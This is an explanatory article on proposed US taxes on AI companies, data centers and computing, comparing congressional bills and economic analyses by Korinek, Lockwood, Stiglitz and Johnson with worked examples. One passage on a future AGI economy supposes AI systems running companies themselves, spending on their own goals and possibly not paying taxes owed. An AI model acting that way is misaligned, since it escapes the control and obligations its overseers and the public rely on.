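Andrea Salinas, a Democratic representative from Oregon, introduced a simpler tax a few days after Wyden's plan appeared. Her Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, H.R. 10102, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. According to Thomson Reuters, it would apply to data centers with a capacity above 1 megawatt, and the money could go to public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup and infrastructure.

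A one-gigawatt data center running at full power all year would owe about $88 million. The retailer's emails would add less than 4 cents a day to its provider's tax bill. The rate would be the same whether the servers ran a chatbot or stored photos.

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054) on July 21. The bill would deny bonus depreciation for property in AI data centers rather than create a new tax, and would require operators to report their electricity and water use. It defines an AI data center as one that devotes at least 20 percent of its use to developing or running AI, but does not explain how to measure that share. The result could differ depending on whether an operator measures floor space, electricity or chip time. A data center could keep bonus depreciation by earning one of the top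 two ratings for green buildings.

Warner's bill would mostly change when companies pay tax, not the total they pay. The owner of a one-gigawatt data center would lose the benefit, calculated earlier at about $760 million, regardless of how much the chips were used.

Warner also wrote the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, which would end bonus depreciation for AI data centers for five years and spend the extra revenue on retraining and other help for workers. The bill describes this as an alternative to "taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly". Workers would not have to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI, so the bill avoids the question of cause that Casar's rule for open-weight models raises. The Labor Department would use signs such as unemployment claims and falling wages to decide whom to help first.

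Congress would in effect be borrowing to pay for the retraining. Slower deductions bring tax payments forward, so the Treasury would collect more in the first few years and less later. The fund would receive the early gains, and the rest of the federal budget would absorb the later losses.

Both sides in the depreciation debate claim to want a neutral tax code. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank that generally favors higher taxes on the wealthy, wants depreciation rules to treat machines roughly like workers, while Lautz and colleagues want them to treat data centers like other investments. S. 5054 would move the tax code closer to the institute's idea of neutrality and further from Lautz and colleagues', because a data center would lose a deduction that a car factory would keep for its robots.

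### Half of a company's stock

Bernie Sanders, who published a report on robot taxes in 2025, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, S. 4825, on June 18. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on large AI companies, payable in their own stock. This is much larger than a tax on robots or tokens. Osmonbekov names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the targets.

The bill's legal definition covers more than three companies. According to Thomson Reuters's report on the text, it applies to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI businesses, which include data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services. A cloud company or a robot maker could therefore owe half its stock too.

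A public fund would hold the shares and pay out 5 percent of its value each year, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. Some of the money would go directly to the American people and some to purposes such as health care, education and housing. For a company worth $1 trillion, the fund would receive $500 billion in stock and pay out $25 billion a year. If all of that were divided equally among 340 million Americans, each would get about $74.

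Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that AI is a public resource, because companies built it from humanity's books, music, computer code and conversations. Osmonbekov reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies, though this does not mean Altman agreed to hand over half of one.

Sanders's bill uses computing power only to help determine which companies the tax covers, so it is not a tax on computing. A company that doubled its computing the following year would owe nothing more, although the public would share in any rise in its stock price and lose money if the price fell. The latest action listed on FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *S 4825* (2026), is the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it.

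Elizabeth Warren has also called for taxing AI companies, based partly on the energy their data centers use, and investing the proceeds in workers. That part of her plan resembles Salinas's bill. Osmonbekov describes Warren's plan as a proposal and mentions no legislation.

No Republican has sponsored any of these taxes. Republicans who worry about AI and jobs have joined Democrats on milder bills. One would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. Another would give companies a tax credit of up to $2,500 a year for each employee they train in AI, which would subsidize the use of AI at work.

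### What the states have enacted

By early August, four state legislatures had ended or suspended their tax breaks for data centers, which costs data centers more than most of these bills would. Ending a sales tax exemption is the nearest thing to a compute tax that any American government has enacted on a large scale, because it raises the price of servers and chips.

The table compares the costs for the owner of the one-gigawatt data center, assuming it runs its own model there and sells $10 billion of AI services a year. The table spreads one-time taxes on equipment over five years.

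| Measure | Yearly cost | Does it tax computing? | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's H.R. 10044, at the starting rates | $300 million | No, mainly AI sales | In two House committees |
| Wyden's receipts tax, at an assumed 2 percent | $198 million | Largely, through the cost of capacity | White paper, with draft text planned for the fall |
| Warner's S. 5054 | About $150 million | Indirectly, through equipment | Introduced July 21 |
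| Salinas's H.R. 10102 | $88 million | Indirectly, through electricity | Introduced in August |
| Sanders's S. 4825 | Half the company's stock, once | No | In the Senate Finance Committee |
| End of a 7 percent state sales tax exemption | $560 million | Yes, through purchases of equipment | Four states had ended or suspended tax breaks by early August |

The ranking depends on the assumptions. If the company sold $20 billion of AI services from the same building, Casar's tax would double to $600 million and the state sales tax would stay the same. An operator can also avoid a state's sales tax by building in another state that still has an exemption, but changing states would not avoid a federal tax.

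Some people who oppose new taxes on AI support repealing data centers' sales tax exemptions. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute warns that blocking data centers would send jobs and tax revenue overseas, but he would start by ending their subsidies because he expects companies to build them without the help. A legislature that ends an exemption also doesn't have to define a token or artificial intelligence, only charge data centers the sales tax that a furniture retailer already pays on its office computers.

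## Anton Korinek's analysis of when to tax compute

The bills in Congress would start taxing AI companies or data centers soon after they passed. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks a government that wants revenue should wait much longer before it taxes computing power. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), he and his colleague Lee Lockwood work out which taxes would serve a country best as machines take over more of its work.

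Korinek has ties to Anthropic, a company that AI taxes would affect. Anthropic named him to a council of ten economic advisers in 2025, according to *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025). The position was unpaid, and Anthropic had no input into the tax analysis, according to a disclosure in *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a plain-language version of the paper. Anthropic later hired him, on leave from the University of Virginia, to lead research on how transformative AI could reshape the economy. He was still doing that work in September 2026 while co-directing a university program on the same subject, according to *One Economist’s Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026).

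The paper's conclusions suit an AI company fairly well, because following them would delay taxes on computing and exempt sales to businesses. They are also milder than the 3 percent tax on AI revenue that Anthropic's chief executive suggested. But Korinek argued against taxing capital in *Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2020), five years before he joined the council, and the theorems behind the argument are decades older.

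### Two rules about what not to tax

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that governments should generally tax the goods and services consumers buy, and not the inputs businesses use to produce them, such as flour in a bakery.

Suppose the furniture retailer pays $100 a day for computing that plans its delivery routes, and the better routes save $105 of fuel. A 10 percent tax on computing raises the cost to $110, so the retailer drops the program and burns the extra fuel. The country now spends $105 on something it could have done for $100, and the Treasury collects nothing. If Congress taxed sofas instead, the retailer would keep the program because it would still cost less than the extra fuel.

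The theorem assumes that the government can set whatever taxes it needs on final goods and can tax away any pure profits. It also assumes that prices include all the harm a product does. If fumes from the delivery trucks make people ill, a tax on fuel can leave the country better off even though fuel is an input.

In a related result from the 1980s, Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd found that in the long run a government should not tax the normal return to capital, the profit an investment must earn to be worth making. Korinek explains the result by treating capital as another input. People build a data center only to produce things they will consume later, and a tax on its return leads them to build fewer. Workers then produce and earn less because they have less equipment, so the tax eventually hurts even the people it was meant to help.

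The damage grows with time, because a tax on interest reduces what a saver can spend in old age far more than what she can spend next year. A person who saves $1,000 at 5 percent interest has $1,050 after one year and about $4,320 after 30. If the government takes 40 percent of the interest, she earns 3 percent and has $1,030 after one year, which is 2 percent less. After 30 years she has about $2,430, which is 44 percent less.

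This rule depends on stronger assumptions than the rule about inputs. In Korinek and Lockwood's version, people plan indefinitely far ahead, can borrow freely, and have earning power that never changes relative to other people's. A young couple who cannot borrow against their future pay might lose if the government replaced a tax on savings with a tax on shopping, because they have no savings but need to buy many things. The economists Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning later re-examined the theorem and found cases in which a government should tax capital permanently. Diamond himself, writing with Emmanuel Saez in 2011, recommended taxing capital income without exempting the normal return.

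Neither rule forbids taxing rent, the profit above the normal return. Suppose investors need a profit of at least $5 million a year to build a $100 million data center, and it would earn $12 million. The extra $7 million is rent. A 50 percent tax on the rent would leave the investors with $8.5 million, so they would still build. A 60 percent tax on the whole profit would leave them with $4.8 million, so they would invest elsewhere.

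Korinek and Lockwood expect AI companies to earn rents from monopoly power and from datasets that nobody can copy. A chipmaker with little competition may earn them too, and a tax on its excess profits would do much less harm than a tax on the chips. But rents are hard to identify. If investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI companies, and nine fail while the tenth returns $10.5 billion, the tenth company's profit looks like an enormous rent. Yet the investors earned only 5 percent overall, and might not have invested if they had expected the government to tax the one success heavily.

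### Why taxes on wages could run dry

Korinek and Lockwood describe the economy with a standard formula, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α). Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labor, and A is productivity. α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much capital matters. If α is 0.4, a 1 percent increase in labor raises output by about 0.6 percent. In a competitive market, an hour's wage equals what that hour adds to output, so workers together receive a share of 1−α, or 60 percent in this example. As AI takes over more work, α rises toward 1 and labor's share falls toward zero.

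A tax on wages cannot raise more than the wages themselves, and in practice it raises less, because people work less when the government takes more of their pay. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that it can raise at most (1−α)/(1+ε(1−α)) of output, where ε is the percentage by which people increase their hours when their take-home pay rises by 1 percent. The table uses ε = 0.5.

| Labor's share of output | Wage tax rate that raises the most money | Most the tax can raise, as a share of output |
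|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 77 percent | 46 percent |
| 45 percent | 82 percent | 37 percent |
| 29 percent | 87 percent | 25 percent |
| 10 percent | 95 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 percent | 99.5 percent | 1 percent |

Nobody recommends rates this high, but they show the limit of what a wage tax can raise. Federal, state and local taxes in the United States come to about 25 percent of output. If labor's share of output fell below about 29 percent, no tax rate on wages alone could raise that much.

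Labor's share of output can fall without labor income falling. Korinek helped write a set of economic scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026. In the most extreme one, AI cuts labor's share from 60 percent to 45.2 percent by 2030 but also makes the economy 32.4 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that total labor income then hardly changes. Workers would receive $59.84 of every $132.40 produced with AI, compared with $60 of the $100 that the economy would have produced without it.

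Taxes on wages would therefore raise about as much money as before, even in a scenario that Anthropic calls extreme. This weakens the warning that federal revenue is about to collapse, unless AI replaces workers without making the economy much bigger. Korinek and Lockwood accept that total wages could rise or fall. They would still look for other sources of revenue, because the growth would go to the owners of capital and leave everyone else further behind. Total wages could also stay the same if clerks lost their jobs and engineers' pay rose by the same amount, but the clerks would still be worse off.

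### A tax on spending

Korinek and Lockwood would gradually replace taxes on wages with taxes on consumption. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth.

If the government taxes all spending at 25 percent, a worker who earns $100 can buy $80 worth of goods and pay $20 in tax. A 20 percent tax on her wages would also leave her with $80. If she instead saves the $100 for a year at 5 percent, she has $105, which buys $84 worth of goods after the spending tax. Under the wage tax, she would save $80 and end up with the same $84. She earns 5 percent for waiting in both cases, so neither tax reduces the normal return on saving.

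A retiree with $100,000 in the bank and no wages would pay nothing under a wage tax, but under a 25 percent consumption tax her savings would buy only $80,000 worth of goods. To make the two systems equal, the government would also have to take 20 percent of everyone's existing savings once. For any consumption tax rate t, the matching rate on wages and existing wealth is t/(1+t), which here is 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent.

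A surprise tax on existing wealth does not discourage saving if it happens only once, since people have already saved the money. But a government cannot easily convince investors that it will never do it again. A consumption tax collects from existing wealth gradually, as people spend it. It is equivalent to a one-time tax on that wealth only if the rate stays constant, because shoppers who expect a higher rate next year will buy goods such as furniture now.

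In the model, the government returns the revenue as an equal payment to everyone, much like Yang's basic income. Suppose nobody works any longer, and one person's capital would pay for $190,000 of spending a year while another's would pay for $10,000. With a 25 percent consumption tax and equal payments, the first can spend $172,000 and the second $28,000, excluding the tax. At 900 percent, the figures are $109,000 and $91,000. An even higher rate would narrow the gap further without discouraging either from saving.

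A rate like that would drive people to the black market or to doing more for themselves at home. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all current American taxes. Even that would be hard to pass. About 170 countries have a value-added tax, a broad tax on consumption, but the United States does not. Lockwood acknowledged to Bloomberg that making such a tax progressive with exceptions for certain income brackets is not politically viable.

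If a government cannot tax consumption enough, the model can justify a tax on the normal return to capital. A small one discourages little saving and takes more from the rich than from the poor. Supporters of a compute tax could use this argument, but it supports taxing capital in general. A tax on data centers alone would shift investment to other capital, such as office towers and car factories, without good reason.

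### Tokens for consumers, but not for businesses

Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to AI. As long as people consume most of what the economy produces, they would tax AI services that people buy for themselves, such as a chatbot subscription or house cleaning by a robot, but exempt tokens that a business buys to make something else.

A value-added tax already works this way. Suppose the rate is 10 percent and a software company buys $10 of tokens for a travel app that it sells to a tourist for $30. The model's developer adds $1 of tax to the software company's bill and sends that $1 to the government. The software company collects $3 of tax from the tourist, subtracts the $1 it has already paid and sends the government the remaining $2. The government receives $3 in total, which is 10 percent of the app's $30 price. The subtraction prevents the double taxation that could occur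 under Casar's bill.

With this exemption, the furniture retailer would owe nothing on the tokens it uses to answer customers' emails. Its customers would pay tax on the sofa instead. If cheaper service cut the sofa's price by $10 and a customer spent the savings on dinner, that dinner would be taxed. A broad consumption tax can tax the gains from AI wherever people spend them, without measuring AI use.

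A token tax alone could not do that. With a business exemption and no broader consumption tax, it would tax household chatbot use and little else. Albrecht objects that a token tax with this exemption is a sales tax or value-added tax on consumer AI services and should not share a name with taxes on computing. He is right about the name, and the difference matters to anyone who cites Korinek in support of a compute tax.

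Consumer AI may warrant a higher tax rate than other purchases because digital services leave records. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments might eventually tax such services more heavily than goods that people can easily sell on the black market. Another part of their analysis points toward a lower rate. A tax on dishwashers encourages people to wash dishes by hand, because nobody taxes their time. A chatbot that plans a family's vacation also saves time, so a heavy tax on it would lead people to waste hours planning trips themselves.

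Compute taxes fare worse at this stage, because they raise the cost of computing for every business that uses it. Korinek and Lockwood compare them to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Steel went into rails, ships and machines, so a higher steel price would have made almost everything else more expensive too.

Casar, Wyden, Salinas, Warner and Sanders introduced or released their proposals after Korinek and Lockwood finished the paper. The table applies the paper's categories to these proposals.

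| Proposal | What it would mainly tax | Fit while people are the main consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's H.R. 10044 | AI sales to consumers and businesses | Partial, because it has no general business exemption |
| Wyden's receipts tax | Data center services and capacity | Poor, because most of these are inputs |
| Salinas's H.R. 10102 | Electricity, an input | Poor, unless the tax reflects harm from using the power |
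| Warner's S. 5054 | The normal return on data centers | Poor, except where current deductions amount to a subsidy |
| Sanders's S. 4825 | Existing wealth, once | Good in theory, if investors believe it will happen only once |

Sanders's bill is the best fit in theory but has the largest practical problem. Investors who had lost half of one company to the government would have little reason to trust a promise not to take half of the next. Korinek and Lockwood reject one-time wealth taxes as impractical for this reason. But they like the idea of a public fund that owns shares in AI companies, since it would earn a lot if AI transformed the economy and little if AI disappointed. A government could build one gradually by buying the shares.

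### When AI systems keep what they produce

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant future in which a consumption tax would fail. In it, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it to build more data centers and power plants. A few owners might hold all this capital and already have everything they want, or the AI systems might run companies by themselves. People would not earn or spend most of the income, so taxes on wages and consumption would miss it.

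To reach that output, the government would have to tax the AI's capital, including the normal return. The paper compares this to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose an AI system starts the year with $100 billion of capital and, after producing more and spending some on its own goals, ends it with $120 billion. A 4 percent tax gives people $4.8 billion and leaves $115.2 billion to grow. A 20 percent tax gives them $24 billion but leaves only $96 billion. If the capital keeps growing at the same pace, the lower rate will raise more each year, starting nine years after the tax is first collected.

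The best tax rate depends on how impatient people are. Economists commonly estimate that people value something a year from now about 4 percent less than the same thing today. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best tax rate equals this discount rate, however productive the AI is and whatever goals it pursues.

The 4 percent tax applies to all the AI's capital, not just its profit. In the example, it takes $4.8 billion of the $20 billion by which the capital grew, or 24 percent of the growth. The 4 percent rate also depends on a convenient assumption about how willing people are to postpone spending. When Korinek and Lockwood assume people are less willing, which they consider more realistic, the best rate in the same example rises to about 11 percent, which would take more than 60 percent of the growth.

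They see a strong case for taxing compute at this stage, because computing power would be the AI's main productive asset. The comparison to steel no longer fits by then, since computing would mostly produce more computing and few things that people use. The existing corporate income tax could be a starting point, but it lets companies deduct interest and depreciation, which exempts much of the normal return. Congress would have to remove those deductions for AGI systems. The model also depends on the AI paying the tax it owes, which may be an optimistic assumption for a system that controls most of the economy.

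Korinek and Lockwood give no test for deciding when this stage has begun. An AI company that reinvests all its income today would not qualify if its owners plan to spend the profits later, because a consumption tax could reach them then. But the change could come quickly. Korinek told Cole that full automation of AI research might set off an explosion in growth "within as little as three years". In the same interview, he said that when it comes to effects on the economy as a whole, "you can't really see AI anywhere yet".

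### Taxing technology to change its direction

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* deals with raising money. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2021), Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, ask whether a government should influence which technologies companies develop. They contrast navigation systems, which let people with little knowledge of a city work as drivers, with autonomous vehicles, which may replace the drivers.

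Korinek and Stiglitz ask what happens when it is expensive or politically impossible to compensate people who lose from companies' choice of technology. If a government could move money from winners to losers at no cost, it would have no reason to interfere with that choice, because it could let companies choose the technology that produces the most and then compensate anyone who lost.

Suppose an industry can use a technology that produces $200, of which workers receive $60 and owners $140. Another technology produces only $196, but workers receive $80 and owners $116. Each company is too small to affect wages, so it considers only the $4 difference in output and chooses the technology that is worse for workers. The government could then raise the workers' income to $80 by taxing the owners. If 10 cents of every dollar were lost in the transfer, the owners would pay about $22 and keep $118,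 more than under the other technology. If 30 cents were lost, they would pay nearly $29 and keep only $111. In that case, the government could leave owners better off and workers no worse off by instead taxing the more productive technology by a little over $4, so that companies chose the other one.

This is an exception to Diamond and Mirrlees's rule, which assumes the government has better ways to redistribute. Other economists, including Costinot and Werning (2019), have derived formulas for the best tax on robots under similar limits.

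In a revised version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) apply the idea to robots that do exactly the same work as people. If such a robot costs $10 an hour, no employer will pay a person more than $10 for that work. A tax of $2 an hour on the robot lets the wage rise to $12. But if the robot's cost later falls to $1, keeping the wage at $12 would require a tax of $11 an hour, and the country would give up most of the benefit of cheap robots. It would do better to let the robots do the work and send people money.

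In the latest version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) conclude that steering technology becomes more valuable as technology starts to reduce the value of labor, but less valuable after a critical threshold. Once labor contributes very little to production, no choice of technology can raise wages much. They argue that the government should then rely more on redistribution and encourage technology that improves people's lives in other ways.

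Steering also requires a tax that falls on the right technology, and computing power is a doubtful target. Korinek and Stiglitz find that better machines often raise wages when workers and machines complement each other. A bakery with faster ovens may need more bakers to fill them. A tax on all computing would raise the price of both those ovens and the machines that replace bakers. Their 2021 draft describes lower taxes on labor as one of the most natural ways to steer technology, and cutting those taxes would not require the government to tell the two kinds of machine apart.

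### How this fits what Korinek told the Journal

Korinek's two lines of research lead to opposite tax policies for the same emails. To raise revenue, the government should exempt the tokens that the furniture retailer buys, because they are an input. But if the tokens replace clerks, the government should tax them to steer technology, because exempting businesses would leave out the companies that decide whom to employ. Korinek and Lockwood avoid a contradiction by leaving steering out of their formal analysis and listing it as something to do before labor loses most of its value. On that timetable, a tax on some uses of computing could make sense now, but not as work disappeared, and then make sense again once AGI systems kept most of what they produced.

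Korinek told the Journal that a compute tax would raise only a little money, which is consistent with both papers. He and Lockwood treat the tax as a secondary way to raise revenue until the AGI stage. Low revenue would not count against a tax meant to steer technology, because companies avoid the tax by choosing technology that employs more people. Korinek's work with Stiglitz gives some support to Simon Johnson's case for slowing automation, but Korinek and Stiglitz aim to change which technologies companies develop, and a tax could slow automation without doing that.

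Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, separated the two purposes in much the same way at Harvard in September. According to 赵 (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, an article on Wallstreetcn, he suggested considering consumption taxes if labor's share of income fell, and described a token tax as a way to discourage companies from adopting too much AI, comparing it to taxes on carbon and tobacco. He also said his team was exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology toward helping workers instead of replacing them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said, as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

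## Whether the tax would slow automation, as Simon Johnson argues

Simon Johnson told the Journal that a compute tax is a sensible lever to consider for slowing how fast companies automate. Korinek and Stiglitz instead want to change which technologies companies develop.

In December 2025, Johnson and Piero Novelli wrote that AI would speed up productivity growth if the people it displaces "can quickly find new, productive, and (ideally) high-paying jobs", a passage quoted in Tax Research UK's *AI on the scale now envisaged will create a recession* (2026). The pace of automation affects how many people need new jobs. Suppose a company wants to cut 30 of its 100 clerk positions, and three clerks retire each year. It could do this over ten years without dismissing anyone, but to finish in two years it would have to dismiss 24 clerks, because only six would have retired.

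Johnson expects AI to move faster than electricity did. He told Bloomberg in an interview that electricity took 35 years to have its full effect on the economy because companies had to build new factories to benefit from it (Curran, 2026, *AI threatens jobs with dignity, says Nobel-winning economist*). AI arrives over the internet, and he recalled that people in nearly every part of the world were using ChatGPT within about a day of its release.

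Johnson predicts "a net loss of good jobs" rather than mass unemployment, with many people pushed into worse jobs. His example is the self-driving taxi company Waymo, which replaces drivers and sometimes pays a gig worker $20 to close a stuck door, work that doesn't come with health insurance. He also worries about computer science graduates who cannot find a first job to start their careers.

Fast automation could still be worth the pain if it made the country much richer, but Johnson doubts that it always does. He told Curran that the productivity gains so far seem "a bit exaggerated" and that companies often adopt AI to gain more control over their workers. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes how a company can profit from automation that makes the country poorer. If the furniture retailer pays a designer $100,000 because she alone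 understands its best-selling line, though she could earn only $80,000 elsewhere, a $90,000 program that does her job saves the retailer $10,000. But the country has spent $90,000 to free someone whose next job produces $80,000 of work. A tax that added a little over $10,000 to the program's price would prevent that loss.

Another argument for slowing automation is that companies may be unable to stop individually. *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All* (Santens, 2026) describes a paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas in which companies keep automating even though they know it will hurt them. If every retailer dismisses its clerks, for instance, fewer people can afford to buy what retailers sell, but a retailer that keeps its clerks loses those customers anyway and also has higher costs. Falk and Tsoukalas recommend an automation tax that makes each company pay for the harm it does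 to the others.

These are arguments for taxing automation, but Johnson has been more cautious about taxing computing. His paper with Daron Acemoglu and David Autor considers nine policies, including stricter antitrust enforcement and public investment in AI for hospitals and schools, but not a compute tax. On taxes, it proposes treating hiring and equipment equally. In April, when Bloomberg asked what governments should do, Johnson suggested lowering the payroll tax.

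### Slower AI or different AI

Johnson's larger aim is what he calls pro-worker AI, which makes people's skills more valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate it with aircraft mechanics, an occupation of 161,000 Americans with median pay of $79,000. They imagine an "Assistant" that suggests tests to a trained mechanic and fills in the paperwork, so the mechanic can take on harder problems. An "Automator" would instead guide an untrained person through each repair, so the airline would no longer need certified mechanics.

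Both tools run on the same chips, so a compute tax raises the cost of both and may lead an airline to drop the Assistant but keep the Automator. Say compute makes up half the price of each tool, and the tax is 10 percent. The Assistant costs $5,000 a year per mechanic and saves $5,200 worth of time. The tax adds $250, so the airline drops it. The Automator costs $20,000 and lets the airline replace a $79,000 mechanic with a $45,000 helper, saving $14,000 after the cost of the tool. The tax adds $1,000, and the airline still buys it. With other numbers, the airline might drop the Automator instead, because a uniform tax first discourages use of the tool with the smallest net benefit for the computing it uses, regardless of its effect on workers.

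Congress could exempt helpful tools, but the IRS would then have to distinguish an Assistant from an Automator, much as Summers predicted in 2017. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), which draws on a critique by the economist Joshua Gans, questions whether policymakers can predict which technologies will help workers. That objection is weaker against a tax meant to slow all AI, since a government that only wants more time does not have to pick the right technology, though such a tax would delay helpful tools too.

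### When the tax changes a company's decision

Albrecht, who opposes the tax, agrees with Johnson that it would slow automation. The size of the slowdown depends on how close the decision to automate was before the tax.

Let W be the yearly cost of a worker, M the price of AI that does the same work, s the share of that price that pays for compute, and t the tax rate. If the seller passes on the whole tax, the company automates when

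M × (1 + s × t) < W.

The bookkeeper from the earlier example costs the retailer $86,120, including payroll tax. If the program that could replace her costs $85,000 and half of that is compute, a 10 percent compute tax adds $4,250, which raises the price to $89,250, and she keeps her job. If the program costs $8,000, with the same share going to compute, the tax adds only $400, and the retailer still saves money by replacing her. Congress would have to set the rate at about 1,950 percent to make the program cost as much as employing her.

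| Price of the program | Price with a 10 percent compute tax | Does the retailer switch? | Tax rate that would save the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85,000 | $89,250 | No | 2.6 percent |
| $80,000 | $84,000 | Yes | 15 percent |
| $60,000 | $63,000 | Yes | 87 percent |
| $40,000 | $42,000 | Yes | 231 percent |
| $20,000 | $21,000 | Yes | 661 percent |
| $8,000 | $8,400 | Yes | 1,953 percent |

The 10 percent tax saves the bookkeeper's job only if the program costs between about $82,000 and $86,120. If 1,000 retailers each had such a bookkeeper, and the programs' prices were spread evenly from zero to $86,120, the tax would save about 48 jobs. It would save more if a lot of automation were barely worthwhile, as Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo assumed in their 2020 model, and fewer if most AI were much cheaper than people.

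Compute may also be much less than half of the cost, because a company has to connect the AI to its other systems and pay someone to check the results. If compute were a tenth of the $85,000, the tax would add only $850, and the retailer would replace the bookkeeper after all.

The difficulty of installing AI already slows automation more than a modest tax would. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan cites a May 2026 Census Bureau survey in which 37 percent of companies with at least 250 employees used AI in any part of their business, compared with 20 percent of those with fewer than 20 employees. Rajan adds that many large companies are still running trials and putting off decisions about hiring and firing, partly because they do not know what AI will cost them. A tax whose future rate was uncertain could prolong that wait, so it might delay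 some decisions that it would not be expected to affect based on the inequality alone. The companies might also put off hiring.

### A tax against falling prices

The $85,000 price of AI is falling while Congress debates the tax. The AI Daily Brief's estimate of a 200-fold yearly fall in token prices overstates the savings, because newer models often use more tokens for each task. But even a much slower fall would soon lower the price of AI by more than a modest tax would raise it.

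When prices fall steadily, a percentage tax delays automation by a fixed amount of time. A 10 percent compute tax raises the program's price by 5 percent, so the retailer switches once the price has fallen by about another 5 percent. That takes 26 days if the price halves every year, and about three days at the AI Daily Brief's rate. If the price fell by only 10 percent a year, the delay would be more than five months, so the same tax could slow warehouse robots more than it slows software.

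If prices halve every year, Congress would need a compute tax of 200 percent to delay the bookkeeper's replacement by one year, and 600 percent to delay it by two. These rates assume that the price of the whole program falls. If only the compute gets cheaper, it makes up a smaller share of the price each year, so a percentage tax on it has less effect.

A fixed charge per token would not shrink in this way. If it added $4,250 a year, the program would always cost at least that much. The charge would therefore protect work that people do for less than that, but not the job of a bookkeeper who costs twenty times as much.

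A compute tax could instead slow the improvement of the models. The Tax Policy Center points out that taxing the computing power used for training discourages that training. If a tax delayed the next generation of models by a year, it would delay every job loss that depends on them, including those that a tax on use is far too small to prevent.

The tax would slow automation only if developers abroad did not train the models instead. ITIF argues that an American tax would do little to slow AI worldwide. If so, American companies could still replace workers with models trained abroad. A tax on sales to American customers would avoid that problem, but it would discourage training only indirectly, by reducing what developers expect to earn in the United States. Johnson is less worried about foreign competition than most people in this debate. He told Bloomberg he did not think China would "eat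 our lunch" if the West were more careful.

### Why economic models recommend a small tax

Economists have calculated how high a tax on robots should be, and most of their rates are far too low to keep cheap software from replacing a bookkeeper. The December 2020 revision of *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) recommends 5.1 percent for the decade starting in 2018, 2.2 percent for the decade starting in 2028, 0.6 percent for the decade starting in 2038, and zero after that.

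Their model has two groups of workers. Robots are any technology that replaces people in routine jobs and makes people in other jobs more productive, and they get cheaper over time. People choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. The government can see how much people earn, but not what kind of work they do or for how many hours, so it cannot simply send money to routine workers.

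The last assumption creates the case for a tax. Suppose the government offers a payment to anyone who earns $40,000. A clerk paid $20 an hour has to work 2,000 hours to earn that much, while an engineer paid $100 an hour can earn it in 400 hours and take the rest of the year off. If the payment is generous, too many engineers will cut their hours to get it. A robot tax raises the clerk's hourly pay relative to the engineer's, which makes cutting hours less attractive to engineers and lets the government offer clerks a larger payment. However, the country loses some of the output that robots would have produced.

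The tax is temporary because it is meant to help people who chose their occupation before robots became cheap. Helping them cannot change that choice, but if young people expected the same help, more of them would train for jobs that robots will soon do. Once the older workers retire, the best tax is zero. Rebelo and colleagues acknowledge that a government would find it hard to keep the tax at zero, since it would always want to tax robots again to help whoever was in routine work at the time.

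Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, start from measured effects on wages and avoid most assumptions about how robots and people work together. One of their main sources, Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of the United States from 1990 to 2007, found that each robot added in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers and that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent. Costinot and Werning then look for the robot tax at which the government could not achieve the same distribution of well-being at lower cost by adjusting the income tax.

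The April 2022 version of their paper puts the tax between 3.78 and 6.42 percent. *Should we tax robots?*, an MIT news article from that December (Dizikes 2022), gives a range of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. The tax is small in both, mainly because the government can already redistribute through the income tax, so the robot tax only has to do what the income tax does badly. It may shrink further as robots spread, because each additional robot then does less to widen the wage gap. Werning told Dizikes that supporters of a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

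A 10 percent compute tax would be close to these recommendations. If compute is half the program's price, the tax raises that price by 5 percent, almost the same as the 5.1 percent robot tax. A tax of about this size saves the bookkeeper's job at $85,000 but not at $80,000. The case for it in the models is that it slightly improves the pay of many workers, which doesn't depend on stopping much automation.

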